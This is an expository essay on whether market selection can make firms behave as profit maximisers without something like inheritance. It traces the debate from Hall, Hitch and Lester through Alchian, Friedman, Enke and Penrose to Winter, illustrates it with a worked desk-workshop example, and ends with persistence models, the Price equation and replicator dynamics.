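# Can selection produce profit or utility maximisation without inheritance? The debate between Alchian, Friedman and Winter

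## The question and the terms needed to answer it

The market selection hypothesis is the claim that competition removes firms or investors that do not behave as maximisers. Economists have used it since the middle of the twentieth century to defend the standard assumption that firms maximise profit against evidence that managers neither try to do this nor know how. Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953 argued that firms that lose money disappear, so the firms that remain will look like profit maximisers whatever their managers intend. Sidney Winter replied in 1964 that selection can have this effect only if something preserves successful behaviour over time. Heredity does this in living things. Firms have no genes, and much of the dispute is about whether anything else in them preserves successful behaviour.

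### The marginalist controversy

The argument grew out of a dispute about how firms set prices. Economists of the 1930s taught that a firm expands its output until marginal cost equals marginal revenue. Marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit. Marginal revenue is the amount that selling one more unit adds to the firm's total revenue. It is usually less than the price, because to sell more, a firm has to lower the price of every unit it sells.

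Suppose a workshop makes desks. Its rent and other fixed costs are 80 a week, and the wood and labour for each desk cost 30. It can sell one desk a week at a price of 100, and has to cut the price by 10 for each additional desk it wants to sell.

| Desks a week | Price | Revenue | Marginal revenue | Marginal cost | Total cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 30 | 110 | −10 |
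| 2 | 90 | 180 | 80 | 30 | 140 | 40 |
| 3 | 80 | 240 | 60 | 30 | 170 | 70 |
| 4 | 70 | 280 | 40 | 30 | 200 | 80 |
| 5 | 60 | 300 | 20 | 30 | 230 | 70 |

The fourth desk adds 40 to revenue and 30 to cost, so it is worth making. The fifth adds only 20 to revenue and still costs 30, so profit peaks at four desks and a price of 70. The rent does not affect this choice, because if it rose by 10, profit would fall by 10 in every row and the best price would still be 70.

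Businessmen said they set prices differently. *Average-cost pricing* (Altomonte, Barattieri and Basu 2015) recounts that in 1936 a group of Oxford economists began sending businessmen questionnaires and inviting them to Oxford to discuss their answers. Robert Hall and Charles Hitch published results from 38 firms in 1939. *The Marginalist Controversy* (Mongin 1997) reports that a high proportion of these firms priced at "full cost", which meant estimating their average cost at some normal level of output and adding a percentage. Suppose the workshop treats four desks a week as normal. Its average cost is then 50, so a markup of 40 per cent gives a price of 70 and a markup of 20 per cent gives 60. The larger markup happens to maximise profit, but *Full Costs, Cost Changes, and Prices* (Heflebower 1955) points out that a rule that ignores demand can do so only by accident. If the rent rose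 by 10, the same markup would raise the workshop's price to 73.50, even though a change in a fixed cost doesn't change the profit-maximising price. Hall and Hitch defended full-cost pricing by arguing that producers cannot know their demand or marginal revenue curves.

Their evidence was weaker than this suggests. Mongin calls the sample unrepresentative. He also notes that Hall and Hitch explained rigid prices by supposing that rivals match a price cut but not a price rise. That explanation works only for a firm that knows something about its demand and maximises profit. Firms also did not always follow the rule. Heflebower reports that a few of the 38 admitted they might charge more than full cost when demand was exceptionally high, and that a larger number might charge less in a deep slump. General Motors computed an elaborate cost-based "standard price" but generally charged less.

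Richard Lester, an economist at Princeton, extended the attack to wages and employment in 1946. A minimum wage had raised relative labour costs in the American South around 1940, yet employment in some of the affected industries then grew more in the South than in the North. Lester collected answers from 58 Southern businessmen on how they responded to higher relative costs. They most often named greater efficiency, followed by labour-saving devices, more sales effort, and changes in price or quality. Cuts in output and employment, the textbook response, came last. The most common answer was also a problem for the theory, since a firm that can become more efficient once wages rise was apparently passing up profit before.

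Fritz Machlup answered Hall, Hitch and Lester together later that year. He distrusted questionnaires, and he argued that the findings counted only against the simplest model, that of short-run profit maximisation under perfect competition. He also compared the businessman to a driver overtaking a truck, a comparison he returned to in *Theories of the Firm* (Machlup 1967). A theorist's driver estimates the speeds of three vehicles and the distances between them to work out whether there is room, whereas a real driver sizes up the situation and goes. The theory can still predict that fog will slow the traffic, though it cannot predict how fog will affect any one driver. In the same way, Machlup held, the theory of the firm explains how a change in conditions moves prices and quantities across a whole industry, and the behaviour of a particular company does not test it. This is a fair account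 of what many economists want from the theory, but it was an incomplete reply to his opponents because, as Mongin observes, part of their evidence was about exactly such changes.

Most American economists treated the matter as settled in marginalism's favour after Heflebower showed at a conference in the early 1950s that markups rise and fall roughly with the business cycle, and so with demand. Mongin thinks they held the theory to too low a standard. Heflebower did not try to test the well-known formula for how large the margin should be at a given sensitivity of demand to price.

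Full-cost pricing is still common. Altomonte and colleagues used a survey of more than 14,000 firms in seven European countries. Among firms that set their own prices as a margin over cost, 73 per cent added the margin to total cost and the rest to variable cost. The share using total cost was 72 per cent among firms with 10 to 19 employees and 74 per cent among those with 250 or more. If marginal-cost pricing helped firms to grow, one would expect large firms to use it more, and they do not. This is only weak evidence, because size has many causes and managers' survey answers are a loose guide to what firms do. The firms also named how demand responds to price as one of the main influences on the size of their markup. In the model that Altomonte and colleagues build, full-cost pricing can even be the best choice for a firm that maximises profit while keeping its risk of bankruptcy below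 a fixed limit.

### Intention and result, action and rule

Lester argued that the theory must be wrong because businessmen do not think in terms of its cost calculations, and Machlup that it must be right because they do. Decades later, Alchian called both "irrelevant positions" (quoted in Levallois 2008, *One Analogy Can Hide Another*). How a manager thinks does not by itself determine how much profit the firm makes. The workshop with the 40 per cent markup earns the maximum although nobody there is trying to, while a manager who studies marginal revenue with a bad estimate of demand will miss it. The debate is easier to follow if "profit maximisation" means only behaviour that yields the highest profit available, whether or not anyone intended it. "As-if maximisation" then means behaviour that matches what a maximiser would do but comes from some other process.

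Uncertainty also complicates the result. Suppose that demand is weak in one year out of five, and that in a weak year every desk fetches 20 less than the table shows. A workshop that still charges 70 then sells two desks a week and makes no profit. One that charges 60 sells three and makes 10, the most anyone could make in such a year. Expected profit, the average over good and bad years weighted by how often they come, is 64 for the workshop that always charges 70 and 58 for the one that always charges 60. But in a weak year, realised profit, which is what a firm has actually earned, is higher for the workshop that charges 60. Since a firm has to pay its bills out of realised profit, one with the better policy can fail because a bad year came early.

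An action, such as charging 70 this year, also differs from a decision rule, which maps circumstances to actions. Only part of a rule is ever tested. Suppose a third workshop charges 70 when demand is strong and 60 when it is weak. Its expected profit is 66, higher than either fixed price yields. As long as demand stays strong, however, it charges the same price and earns the same profit as the workshop that always charges 70, so competition does not favour one over the other. Several years of strong demand could therefore leave an industry full of firms that charge the right price for those years but would fail to lower it if demand weakened. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote Richard Nelson and Winter on a related difficulty, which is that the ranking of decision rules by profitability may change when market conditions do.

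### What natural selection requires

For firms, selection means differences in survival or growth that depend on differences in behaviour. Biologists require more than this for evolution by natural selection. In 1980 the biologist Richard Lewontin gave a much-cited set of conditions: the members of a population vary; the variation is partly heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents; and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, tests this and similar sets of conditions against difficult cases. He ends by summarising evolution by natural selection as change in a population due to variation among its members, where the variation causes different rates of reproduction and is inherited.

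The word "causes" excludes luck. If a flood ruins mostly workshops with low markups, high markups become more common, but this is not selection for high markups. The same holds if workshops with high markups also tend to have good locations, and the location is what keeps them open. To explain the behaviour of surviving firms by selection, one has to show that this behaviour helped them survive.

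Godfrey-Smith argues that inheritance requires only that parents and offspring be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. But this resemblance does not guarantee that selection will change the population. In an example he takes from the philosopher Robert Brandon, twelve individuals differ in wealth. The wealthier ones leave more offspring, and wealth passes from parent to offspring fairly reliably (the regression slope of offspring on parent is 0.74). But offspring also tend to end up somewhat poorer than their parents, by just enough to cancel the effect of the wealthy having more offspring, so the population does not change. The same could happen with firms if those who copy a successful business regularly copy it a little badly.

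The case Godfrey-Smith calls culling bears most directly on Alchian and Friedman. A population contains two types, one of which dies of disease at a higher rate, and nobody reproduces. The hardier type becomes more common. Lewontin's 1980 conditions exclude this from evolution by natural selection because there are no offspring, but other definitions count differences in survival alone as differences in fitness. Godfrey-Smith treats culling as part of the process but insufficient by itself, and he sees little point in arguing over the exact boundary. For firms, the useful term is filtering, which means selection that only removes or shrinks existing units and creates no new ones resembling the winners.

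A simple example shows the limits of filtering. Suppose 20 of 100 workshops use a good pricing rule and 80 use a bad one, and half of those with the bad rule close every year. After three years, only 10 workshops with the bad rule are left. The share using the good rule has risen from 20 to 67 per cent, but their number is still 20. Suppose 70 new workshops then replace those that closed. If they choose their rules as the original hundred did, 14 choose the good one, and its share falls to 34 per cent. If they copy survivors at random, the share stays at about 67 per cent, and the next round of closures starts from that higher level.

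Filtering also cannot produce a rule that nobody uses. Blume and Easley remark that if no firm maximises profit, then no profit-maximising firm can be selected. Cumulative evolution can produce new rules because newcomers copy a successful rule with small changes, and others then copy the changes that turn out well. After enough rounds, the industry may contain a rule that no firm had at the start. The workshop that lowers its price in weak years could arise this way, if an imitator of a fixed-price workshop tried a discount one slow winter.

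All this requires inheritance in a broader sense than the biological one, meaning any process that makes later behaviour resemble the earlier behaviour that succeeded. Imitation by a newcomer counts, and so does persistence, the degree to which a firm behaves next year as it did this year. The arithmetic above relied on an unstated assumption of persistence, namely that the 20 good workshops would keep their good rule throughout.

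### Three questions in one

Whether selection produces maximisation is more than one question. Blume and Easley distinguish whether the market selects for profit maximisers from whether the economy behaves in the long run as if only profit maximisers existed. It helps to add a third between them, giving the three questions below.

- Does selection favour maximisers, in the sense that they survive or grow better than other firms?
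- Does selection make maximisers common?
- Does the industry as a whole behave as if all its firms maximised?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. In the example, selection favoured the good workshops every year, but two thirds of the industry still priced badly once newcomers had chosen their rules afresh. Selection may not favour a firm that maximises expected profit if that policy leaves it with too little money to get through a bad year.

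Machlup's defence of the theory concerns the industry as a whole, and at that level the as-if claim can be partly true even if no firm maximises. Suppose that each workshop has a town to itself, that half of them always charge 70 and half always charge 60, and that demand weakens permanently. A maximiser would cut its price from 70 to 60. None of these workshops changes its price, but those that charge 70 now earn nothing. If their owners close them, the average price falls from 65 to 60, the price maximisers would have set. Someone who looked only at prices would think the theory confirmed. But output would be lower than the theory predicts, because half the towns would have no workshop until somebody opened a new one. The new owner's price would depend on whom, if anyone, he copied.

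In Blume and Easley's 2002 model, only profit maximisers survive in any steady state, but the industry may never reach one. Prices depend on which firms hold the capital, so each firm's profitability changes as others grow and shrink, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

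## How Alchian and Friedman argued from survival to profit maximisation

Armen Alchian came to the problem through statistics. From 1946 he taught at the University of California, Los Angeles, and advised RAND, a research organisation financed by the US Air Force. One of his first jobs there was to test manufacturers' formulas for predicting how much labour each additional aircraft would take. Levallois reports that these predictions were wrong by 25 per cent on average over a run of 1,000 aircraft. Alchian concluded in 1949 that nobody could choose reliably between two programmes unless their estimated costs differed by more than the likely error.

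He was also discussing the exchange between Lester and Machlup with his graduate students. In *Choice and Cost under Uncertainty*, Alchian (2006) recalls telling the class that both men should have read Darwin, because what matters is whether an action has survival value, not how a businessman chose it. His colleague Stephen Enke urged him to write this up. Milton Friedman refereed the paper for the *Journal of Political Economy* and sent an encouraging letter. The journal published the paper in 1950.

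### Profit as an instruction and profit as a result

Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) begins with a point he credits to the economist Gerhard Tintner. Under uncertainty, each action has a range of possible outcomes, and the ranges of different actions overlap. One action may have a higher average outcome than another but also a wider spread. Alchian thought it made no sense to ask which of the two is the maximum.

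The workshop that faces weak demand one year in five is in this position. A price of 70 brings a higher average profit than a price of 60 but also a wider spread, so 70 earns more in some years and 60 in others. An owner cannot choose between them just by deciding to "maximise profit", unless the worst result of one price is better than the best result of the other.

Alchian argued that choosing the price with the higher average profit ignores the spread of possible profits, which is what uncertainty adds. He accepted that an owner can rationally prefer one distribution of outcomes to another and choose the one he likes best. But a cautious owner and a bold one will choose differently without either making a mistake, so "maximise profit" is an incomplete instruction when outcomes are uncertain. Once the year is over, though, one can say which price would have earned the most.

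Survival depends on results of this second kind. Alchian wrote that firms that realise positive profits survive and firms that suffer losses disappear. Making a positive profit is a much weaker requirement than maximising profit. When demand is strong, four of the five prices in the workshop's table yield a profit, and a workshop that charges 90 stays open while making only half the profit it could.

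Alchian also held that firms make positive profits by being better than their actual competitors, whether or not they come close to a perfect one. In the same way, the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf. Alchian treated beating competitors and making a positive profit as the same requirement, but they can differ. A workshop with no competitors in its town only has to cover its costs, while a firm with excellent rivals may be well run by any ordinary measure and still lose money. How close a firm must come to maximum profit to survive therefore depends on its competitors.

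### Order without foresight

Alchian first removed all foresight and motive from his account to find out how much selection could do alone. In his example, thousands of travellers set out from Chicago and pick their roads at random, but only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict that everyone still moving will soon be on it. An observer might mistake those travellers' luck for wisdom. If somebody then moves the petrol to another road, some of the stranded travellers can start again, so the pattern of traffic changes even though no traveller has changed his route.

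This is pure filtering, and the prediction depends on two features of the story. Each traveller keeps to his road, so someone who found petrol yesterday will find it today. The stranded travellers are also still in their cars on the other roads when the petrol moves. Bankrupt firms do not usually wait for conditions to improve. An industry that has already lost its unsuited firms needs another source of variety when conditions change, and Alchian did say that his argument required a varied set of travellers.

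Alchian used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel to argue that luck alone could explain long-lived firms and inherited fortunes. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Each pair goes on until the player who won the first toss has lost his lead. Alchian reported that about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand years if the players left the game to their heirs.

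The chance that a pair is still playing after N tosses is roughly √(2/(πN)). For a million pairs, this gives about 80 still playing after ten years and 8 after a thousand, a little below Alchian's figures. Half the pairs finish on the second toss, but half of those still playing after ten years will still be playing after forty. This is because one player in each old pair has built up a lead by luck, and a large lead takes a long time to lose. Someone who saw only the failure rates might wrongly conclude that the old pairs had learned something.

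Alchian inferred that a firm's age is no evidence of skill until one knows how many firms started out and how large and frequent their risks were. Everyone in Borel's game behaves the same way, so some players survive without any selection. Some firms in a real industry will also have survived by luck, like the last Parisians in the game, which makes it harder to infer good behaviour from survival.

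### A wage rise that no firm responds to

Alchian answered Lester by arguing that economists can predict how an industry will change even if individual firms succeed by luck. Suppose every businessman truthfully says that he does not adjust his workforce when wages rise. After a rise, firms that use less labour relative to capital will still have lower costs than the rest, and so a better chance of surviving. As high-cost firms close, the industry's average ratio of labour to capital falls.

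Suppose an industry has 100 factories with equal output. Fifty of them use four workers and one machine each, and the other fifty use two workers and three machines. A worker and a machine each cost 100 a week, so every factory has weekly costs of 500. If the wage rises to 110, costs go up to 540 in the first group and 520 in the second. If the output price then gives each factory a weekly revenue between those two figures, the first group starts to lose money. By the time half of that group has closed, the industry's ratio of workers to machines has fallen from 1.5 to about 1.1, although no factory has changed its own mix.

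Alchian concluded that the kind of questionnaire economists had used could not test marginal productivity theory, which links how much labour firms employ to what it adds to output. This was a good argument against Lester's survey of 58 businessmen, but a less complete answer to his other evidence. Lester had also found that employment in some affected industries grew more in the South than in the North after the minimum wage took effect, and Alchian himself said the theory should be tested on whole industries.

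He was cautious about such predictions. He wrote that how much confidence they deserve depends on how close firms were to the best arrangement before the change. Factories that were wasting labour before the wage rise might respond by wasting less, and greater efficiency was the response Lester's businessmen named most often.

### Imitation and the nearsighted grasshopper

Alchian believed that businessmen, unlike his travellers, act with foresight and purpose. In the second half of the paper he brought these back by considering people who want profits but do not know how to maximise them. Such people copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common. Alchian used this copying to explain conventional markups, standard accounting ratios and the habit of following a leader's prices. The markup pricing that Hall and Hitch had found could thus be a practice that had worked in the past and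 that firms had turned into a rule.

Copying also gives a businessman an excuse if he fails, since a failed experiment looks worse than a failure by accepted methods. Sometimes he copies badly and the error turns out to be an improvement that others then copy, so imitation can produce innovation. Alchian named "imitation, innovation, and positive profits" as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. Imitation was therefore his explanation of how successful practices are passed on, but he did not explain how accurately firms copy or how they tell which features of a successful firm made it successful.

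Alchian doubted that any of this leads to an optimum. Trial and error reaches one only if a firm can tell whether each trial succeeded and every step on the way is an improvement. A nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can crawl to the top of the rock it is on, but to reach the top of the mound it might first have to go down. Similarly, a workshop can find its best price by trying one after another, but if the first years of building a mechanised factory bring losses, it may never discover that the factory would earn more.

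Learning by trial and error is even harder when conditions change, because a firm whose profit rises after it tries a new method cannot tell whether the method or the change in conditions caused the rise. It learns only whether the result was tolerable. Alchian called the evidence on whether real firms meet the requirements for convergence "overwhelmingly unfavorable".

Alchian also pointed out that how common a type of behaviour becomes depends on both the probability that somebody tries it and the probability that it survives once tried. With enough variety, the first probability may not matter much. If enough people bet at random on eight horse races, one of them will pick all eight winners. But Alchian saw no general reason to think that the actions most likely to survive are also the ones most likely to be tried. He wrote that an economist "may be pushing his luck too far" in arguing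 that actions would converge on those people would have chosen with perfect foresight.

### Friedman's stronger claim

Friedman (1953) used selection for a different purpose in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, to argue that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions. He suggested that the leaves of a tree are arranged as if each one sought the most sunlight it could get, given the position of its neighbours. Leaves do not actually seek sunlight, but they grow more densely where there is more of it, which produces the same arrangement.

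His second example was an expert billiard player. We could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls and could do the calculations instantly. We trust the prediction because a player who could not reach essentially the same result by some means would not be an expert, not because anyone believes he does the calculations.

Friedman applied the same reasoning to firms. He wrote that, under a wide range of circumstances, individual firms behave as if they knew their costs and demand and pushed every line of action to the point where marginal cost equals marginal revenue. He thought a businessman's statement that he prices at average cost was about as uninformative as a billiard player's statement that he "just figures it out".

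Friedman defended the maximisation hypothesis partly by arguing that firms which did not come close to maximising would be unlikely to last. The immediate cause of a firm's behaviour could be "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot". A firm whose behaviour happens to be consistent with maximisation prospers and acquires resources with which to expand, while one whose behaviour is not tends to lose resources and can survive only with resources from outside. Friedman did not elaborate on this exception, but it would cover a subsidy, a lenient bank or an owner with a private fortune. He gave more weight to what he saw as the hypothesis's record of being applied to countless problems without its implications failing, although he admitted that this record was very hard to document.

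Friedman claimed much more than Alchian had. For Alchian, a firm only had to make a profit to survive, and he made predictions only about the make-up of an industry. Friedman's hypothesis is about individual firms and maximum profit. Both men expected profitable firms to grow relative to others, but Friedman did not mention imitation, so in his account success spreads only through growth.

The billiard player example does not support so strong a conclusion, because experts only have to be better than other players. A man who misses one difficult shot in ten is an expert if everyone else misses two. Firms that fail to maximise do not always lose resources, either. In a strong year, the workshop that charges 60 makes a profit of 70 and can use it to expand, though more slowly than a workshop that charges 70. "Random chance" is a further difficulty. If chance decided a firm's behaviour afresh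 every year, a firm that had grown after a good decision would be no more likely than any other to decide well next time. Winter criticised this gap in the argument in 1964.

Friedman accepted Alchian's point about uncertainty in a footnote. He replaced "profits" with "expected returns" and added that the issue was not basic to his discussion. The issue does matter to the argument from selection, because a firm grows out of the returns it realises, though it may not be basic to how theories should be tested. The workshop that always charges 70 has the higher expected profit, but after a weak year it has no profit to fund growth.

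### How fierce competition has to be

In a 1951 article, Enke had already proposed that survival and maximisation coincide in industries where firms compete actively, rather than operate as isolated monopolies. In the long run, he argued, only firms that have come close to their best possible position, by luck or skill, will earn the normal profit they need to survive. (Normal profit is the least that will keep an owner in the trade, and economists count it as a cost.) Economists can then predict what the whole industry will do by treating all its firms as skilled maximisers of long-run profit.

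The workshop's table shows how this could happen. Suppose demand is always strong, and would-be desk makers bid against each other for premises until the rent rises from 80 a week to 160. Every profit in the table then falls by 80. A workshop that charges 70 now just breaks even, one that charges 80 or 60 loses 10 a week, and the others lose more. The best price is still 70, but it is now the only price at which a workshop can stay open.

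Rents will rise that far only if some workshop is already charging 70. If every workshop charges either 80 or 60, none can afford a rent above 150. At that rent they all break even and survive, and nobody earns the extra 10 a week that a price of 70 would bring. So even fierce competition raises the standard only to the level of the best firm present, as Alchian's remark about actual competitors implies. Enke's conclusion needs the further assumption that some firm has found the best position.

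Edith Penrose, who had studied under Machlup, objected in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952) that Alchian's argument assumes the profit motive he claimed to do without. Animals and plants multiply beyond what their surroundings can support, so they compete whether or not they want anything, but firms multiply only because people start and expand them in the hope of making money. Without that hope, there may not be enough competition to eliminate any firm. If nobody in the desk trade wanted to open another workshop, the rent would stay at 80, and workshops could go on charging anything from 60 to 90.

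Penrose also doubted that economists could know the conditions for survival if businessmen did not. This is a weak point in the story of the travellers, where only the economist knows which road has petrol.

Penrose also objected to the biological analogy itself. She held that an analogy can explain something only if the two processes have enough in common, and that firms differ from organisms because conscious motives drive them. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, argues that commentators have overlooked a political side to her criticism. Penrose wrote that such analogies give the growth of firms an "aura of 'naturalness'" and draw attention away from human decisions and public policy. In a footnote she cited John D. Rockefeller, who had called the growth of a large business "merely a survival of the fittest". She granted that Alchian had avoided the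 crudities of nineteenth-century social Darwinism. Her political criticism has less force against Alchian than her point about motives, because a theory can be correct even if it lends itself to bad politics.

Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory "stands independently of the biological analogy". He said that an early draft had not mentioned biology and that he added the comparison because readers thought it would help. Levallois's study of Alchian partly supports this, tracing the logic of his original paper to statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the steady pressure of a gas from the erratic motion of its molecules. Alchian himself had remarked in a footnote that atoms do not know the laws of nature.

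This reply deals with the complaint about analogies, but it does not explain where competition comes from. Penrose's objection on that point holds for the travellers but is weaker against the paper as a whole, since the businessmen in its second half do pursue profit. Alchian denied only that they know how to maximise it, and people who want more money can compete hard without that knowledge. Penrose and other critics also thought it a serious weakness that Alchian had named nothing in a firm that would make its behaviour persist, as genes do in an organism. Dropping the analogy does not help with this, because the argument still needs the travellers to keep to their roads.

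### Claims about firms and claims about industries

Later economists often treated the two papers as a single argument, "the Alchian-Friedman argument". Kay (1995), in *Alchian and 'the Alchian thesis'*, objects that Alchian carefully rejected the thesis that natural selection produces profit-maximising firms, and blames the confusion on readers who relied on Friedman's account of Alchian. Levallois thinks Alchian and Friedman were closer than Kay suggests, because he reads Alchian's model as driving an industry towards a predetermined end.

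Alchian's 1950 paper mostly supports Kay. Alchian wrote that the conditions of survival may push survivors towards an optimum that nobody can know, but he qualified the remark with his doubts about convergence. He was less careful in the recollection of his class, first published in 1996, where he wrote that competitive trial and error will evolve towards the fittest, "whom economists characterize as profit maximizers".

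Jack Vromen, a philosopher of economics, separates the positions more clearly in *Economic Evolution* (1995). He distinguishes the claim that every surviving firm behaves as a maximiser would from the claim that industries respond to changed conditions as the theory of maximising firms predicts. Friedman made the first claim. Alchian defended a cautious form of the second, which covered only the direction of the response, not its size. Enke limited his argument to competitive industries and used the first claim to support the second.

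The factory example shows that the second claim can be true when the first is false. The industry shifts towards machines, as the theory predicts, while half of the labour-heavy factories are still open and losing money. But the shift could happen only because some factories already used less labour than others. If all 100 had used four workers per machine, the wage rise might have closed many of them, and the survivors would still use four.

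## Winter's objection that success must carry behaviour forward

Sidney Winter took up Friedman's argument in a doctoral dissertation that he began in 1959 and finished at Yale in 1964. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls that substantial evidence already suggested a close look at firms would not support profit maximisation. Friedman answered that this did not matter, because selection would produce maximisation regardless of what one found inside the firms. Winter tested that answer with simple models of an industry in which firms grow and shrink. He found that Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned.

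The most basic of these is that a firm goes on behaving in the way that made it grow. Friedman had allowed "random chance" as a possible cause of a firm's behaviour. Winter objected in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (Winter 1964) that if chance decides afresh in every period, a firm that maximises profit today and grows as a result has no tendency to maximise it tomorrow. For example, a desk maker who draws his price out of a hat every January might draw 70 one year, earn the maximum of 80 a week, and use the money to open a second workshop in another town. The next January he still draws his price from the hat and gets 90, so he now has two workshops earning half of what they could.

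Friedman wrote that a business will prosper "whenever" its behaviour happens to be consistent with maximisation. This desk maker does prosper in the years when he draws 70. But when he later draws a bad price, he still has what he gained in the good years, so his growth does not put more of the trade's capital under good prices.

*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* presents Winter's article as an attempt to work out the conditions under which an evolutionary process would lead firms to behave as profit maximisers. To state these conditions, Winter distinguished an "action" from a "rule of action". Tokumaru, in *Innovation and Organization*, gives the example of a firm that always sets its price by adding 20 per cent to its average cost. Its price changes when its costs do, but its rule stays the same. For Winter, such rules provide the continuity that selection needs, and they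 can govern investment and research as well as prices.

### Generations, genes and replicators

Biological language became more prominent in this argument after 1964. Winter wrote in 1975 that without a causal link between the characteristics of one generation and those of the next, "there could be no natural selection and no evolution". The claim about natural selection is too strong if selection means differences in growth that depend on differences in behaviour. The desk maker grows faster in years when he charges 70, so there is selection for charging 70, but its effect is gone by the following January.

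Tokumaru calls the continuity that Winter required a "genetic mechanism". Richard Nelson and Winter compared a firm's routines to genes in their 1982 book. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) applied to firms the terms "replicator", something that gets copied, and "interactor", the thing whose success or failure determines which replicators get copied. In *Why we need a generalized Darwinism* (2006), they argued that variation, selection and inheritance are necessary to explain how any population of varied, replicating entities evolves, in society as much as in nature.

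Winter's objection does not require anything to be copied, because a firm that grows and keeps its habits already provides the continuity he asked for. Tokumaru similarly argues that the logic of selection itself requires a distinction between rule and action, whether or not anyone compares firms to organisms. If he is right, economists cannot escape Winter's objection by dropping the biological analogy, as Alchian tried to do in his reply to Penrose.

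### How much persistence is enough

An invented example shows how much selection depends on behaviour persisting. Firms that maximise profit earn 10 per cent on their capital each period, all other firms earn 5 per cent, and every firm reinvests all its earnings. Maximisers start with half the industry's capital. There are so many firms that good and bad luck average out.

If no firm ever changes its behaviour, the maximisers' capital grows by a factor of 1.10 each period and everyone else's by 1.05. The ratio of maximisers' capital to everyone else's therefore rises by a factor of 1.10/1.05, or about 1.048, each period. It starts at 1 and must reach 9 for maximisers to hold 90 per cent of the capital, which takes 48 periods.

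Now suppose every firm tosses a coin at the start of each period to decide whether to maximise. Out of 100 units of capital, the 50 that belong to maximisers grow to 55 and the other 50 grow to 52.5, so the firms that have just maximised own 51.2 per cent of the total. After the next toss, half of the capital in each group belongs to firms that will maximise in the coming period, so the maximisers' share returns to 50 per cent at the start of every period.

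Most real firms presumably fall somewhere between these extremes. Let each firm keep its behaviour with probability h and otherwise toss the coin. If maximisers hold a share p of the capital in one period, their share in the next is

h × 1.10p/(1.05 + 0.05p) + (1 − h) × ½

The fraction is the share that maximisers reach through growth, and the last term is the share added by the coin toss. The maximisers' share stops changing when this expression equals p, which happens at 60 per cent when h is 0.9 and at about 90 per cent when h is 0.99.

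| Chance of keeping behaviour (h) | Maximisers' share after 10 periods | After 50 | After 100 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 61% | 84% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 61% | 91% | 99% | 100% |

The second row is surprising. When h is 0.9, a firm tosses the coin once in ten periods on average, and half of the tosses leave its behaviour unchanged, so it behaves next period as it did in this one 95 times out of 100. Yet two fifths of the capital remains with firms that do not maximise, because ten periods is too short for an advantage of 5 percentage points to accumulate. When h is 0.99, the average wait between tosses is a hundred periods, which is long enough for maximisers to grow much larger than the other firms.

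A habit that brings a smaller advantage therefore has to be more durable. If the other firms earned 7.5 per cent instead of 5, the advantage would be half as large, and with h at 0.9 the maximisers' share would settle at only 55 per cent.

Assuming even odds also favours Friedman's argument. There are usually many more ways to run a firm badly than to run it as well as possible, so a firm that picks a new behaviour at random will probably not pick the best one. If a random pick produced a maximiser one time in ten, the long-run share of maximisers would be 16 per cent with h at 0.9 and 81 per cent with h at 0.99.

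Speed is a separate difficulty. Even with full persistence, if a period is a year, maximisers take nearly half a century to go from holding half of the capital to nine tenths. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* warns that when adjustment is slow, the pattern observed at a given moment may differ from the one the process would eventually reach. An economist who found many badly run firms in an industry could not tell from this alone whether selection was failing or had not finished.

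### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who had turned to population genetics, published in 1970 a general way of separating what selection does to a population from what happens to its members' own traits. It can be written for firms as follows. Let z be 1 for a firm that maximises and 0 for one that does not, and let w be the factor by which the firm's capital grows. Z and W are the averages of z and w across the industry, counting each firm in proportion to its capital, so Z is simply the maximisers' share. Δz is the change in a firm's own behaviour between this period and the next: −1 if it stops maximising, +1 if it starts, and 0 if it carries on as before. Then

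ΔZ = Cov(w, z)/W + E(w·Δz)/W

where E stands for the same capital-weighted average. The first term measures selection. The covariance is positive if maximisers grow faster than the average firm. The second term measures transmission, that is, how far firms fail to carry their behaviour into the next period.

A firm's share of the industry's capital in the next period is its present share multiplied by w/W, so next period's average is E(w(z + Δz))/W. Subtracting Z gives (E(wz) − WZ)/W + E(w·Δz)/W, where E(wz) − WZ is the covariance of w and z.

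When every firm tosses a coin each period, W is 1.075. E(wz) is half of 1.10, or 0.55, and WZ is 0.5375, so the covariance is 0.0125. Dividing by W gives a selection term of about 0.0116, which is the rise from 50 to 51.2 per cent. For the transmission term, half of the maximisers stop maximising, and after growth they hold 0.275 units of capital for every unit the industry started with. Half of the other firms start maximising, and they hold 0.2625. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives −0.0125, and dividing by W gives a transmission term of about −0.0116, which exactly cancels the selection term.

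Selection still favours maximisers after their share stops rising. It does so by the same amount in every period, but the coin toss reverses the gain each time. Selection therefore favours maximisers without making them common. When h is 0.9, the same balance holds with the maximisers' share at 60 per cent. Selection then adds about 1.1 percentage points per period, and the occasional coin toss removes as much.

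The equation is an identity, true of any population, so it cannot predict how firms will behave. The persistence of behaviour has to come from observation or assumption. The equation's first term also includes every association between behaviour and growth, even those due to luck.

### Replicator dynamics

If every firm keeps its behaviour, Δz is zero for all of them and the transmission term disappears. The equation can then follow any type of firm, not only maximisers. For a type with a share x of the industry's capital and a growth factor w, the covariance works out as x(w − W), and so

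Δx = x(w − W)/W

This is the replicator dynamic in discrete time. A type's share rises if the type grows faster than the industry average and falls if it grows more slowly. When the periods are very short, the rule becomes dx/dt = x(r − R), where r is the type's rate of growth and R is the average rate. Economists who model market selection often start from one of these two forms, and so assume full persistence.

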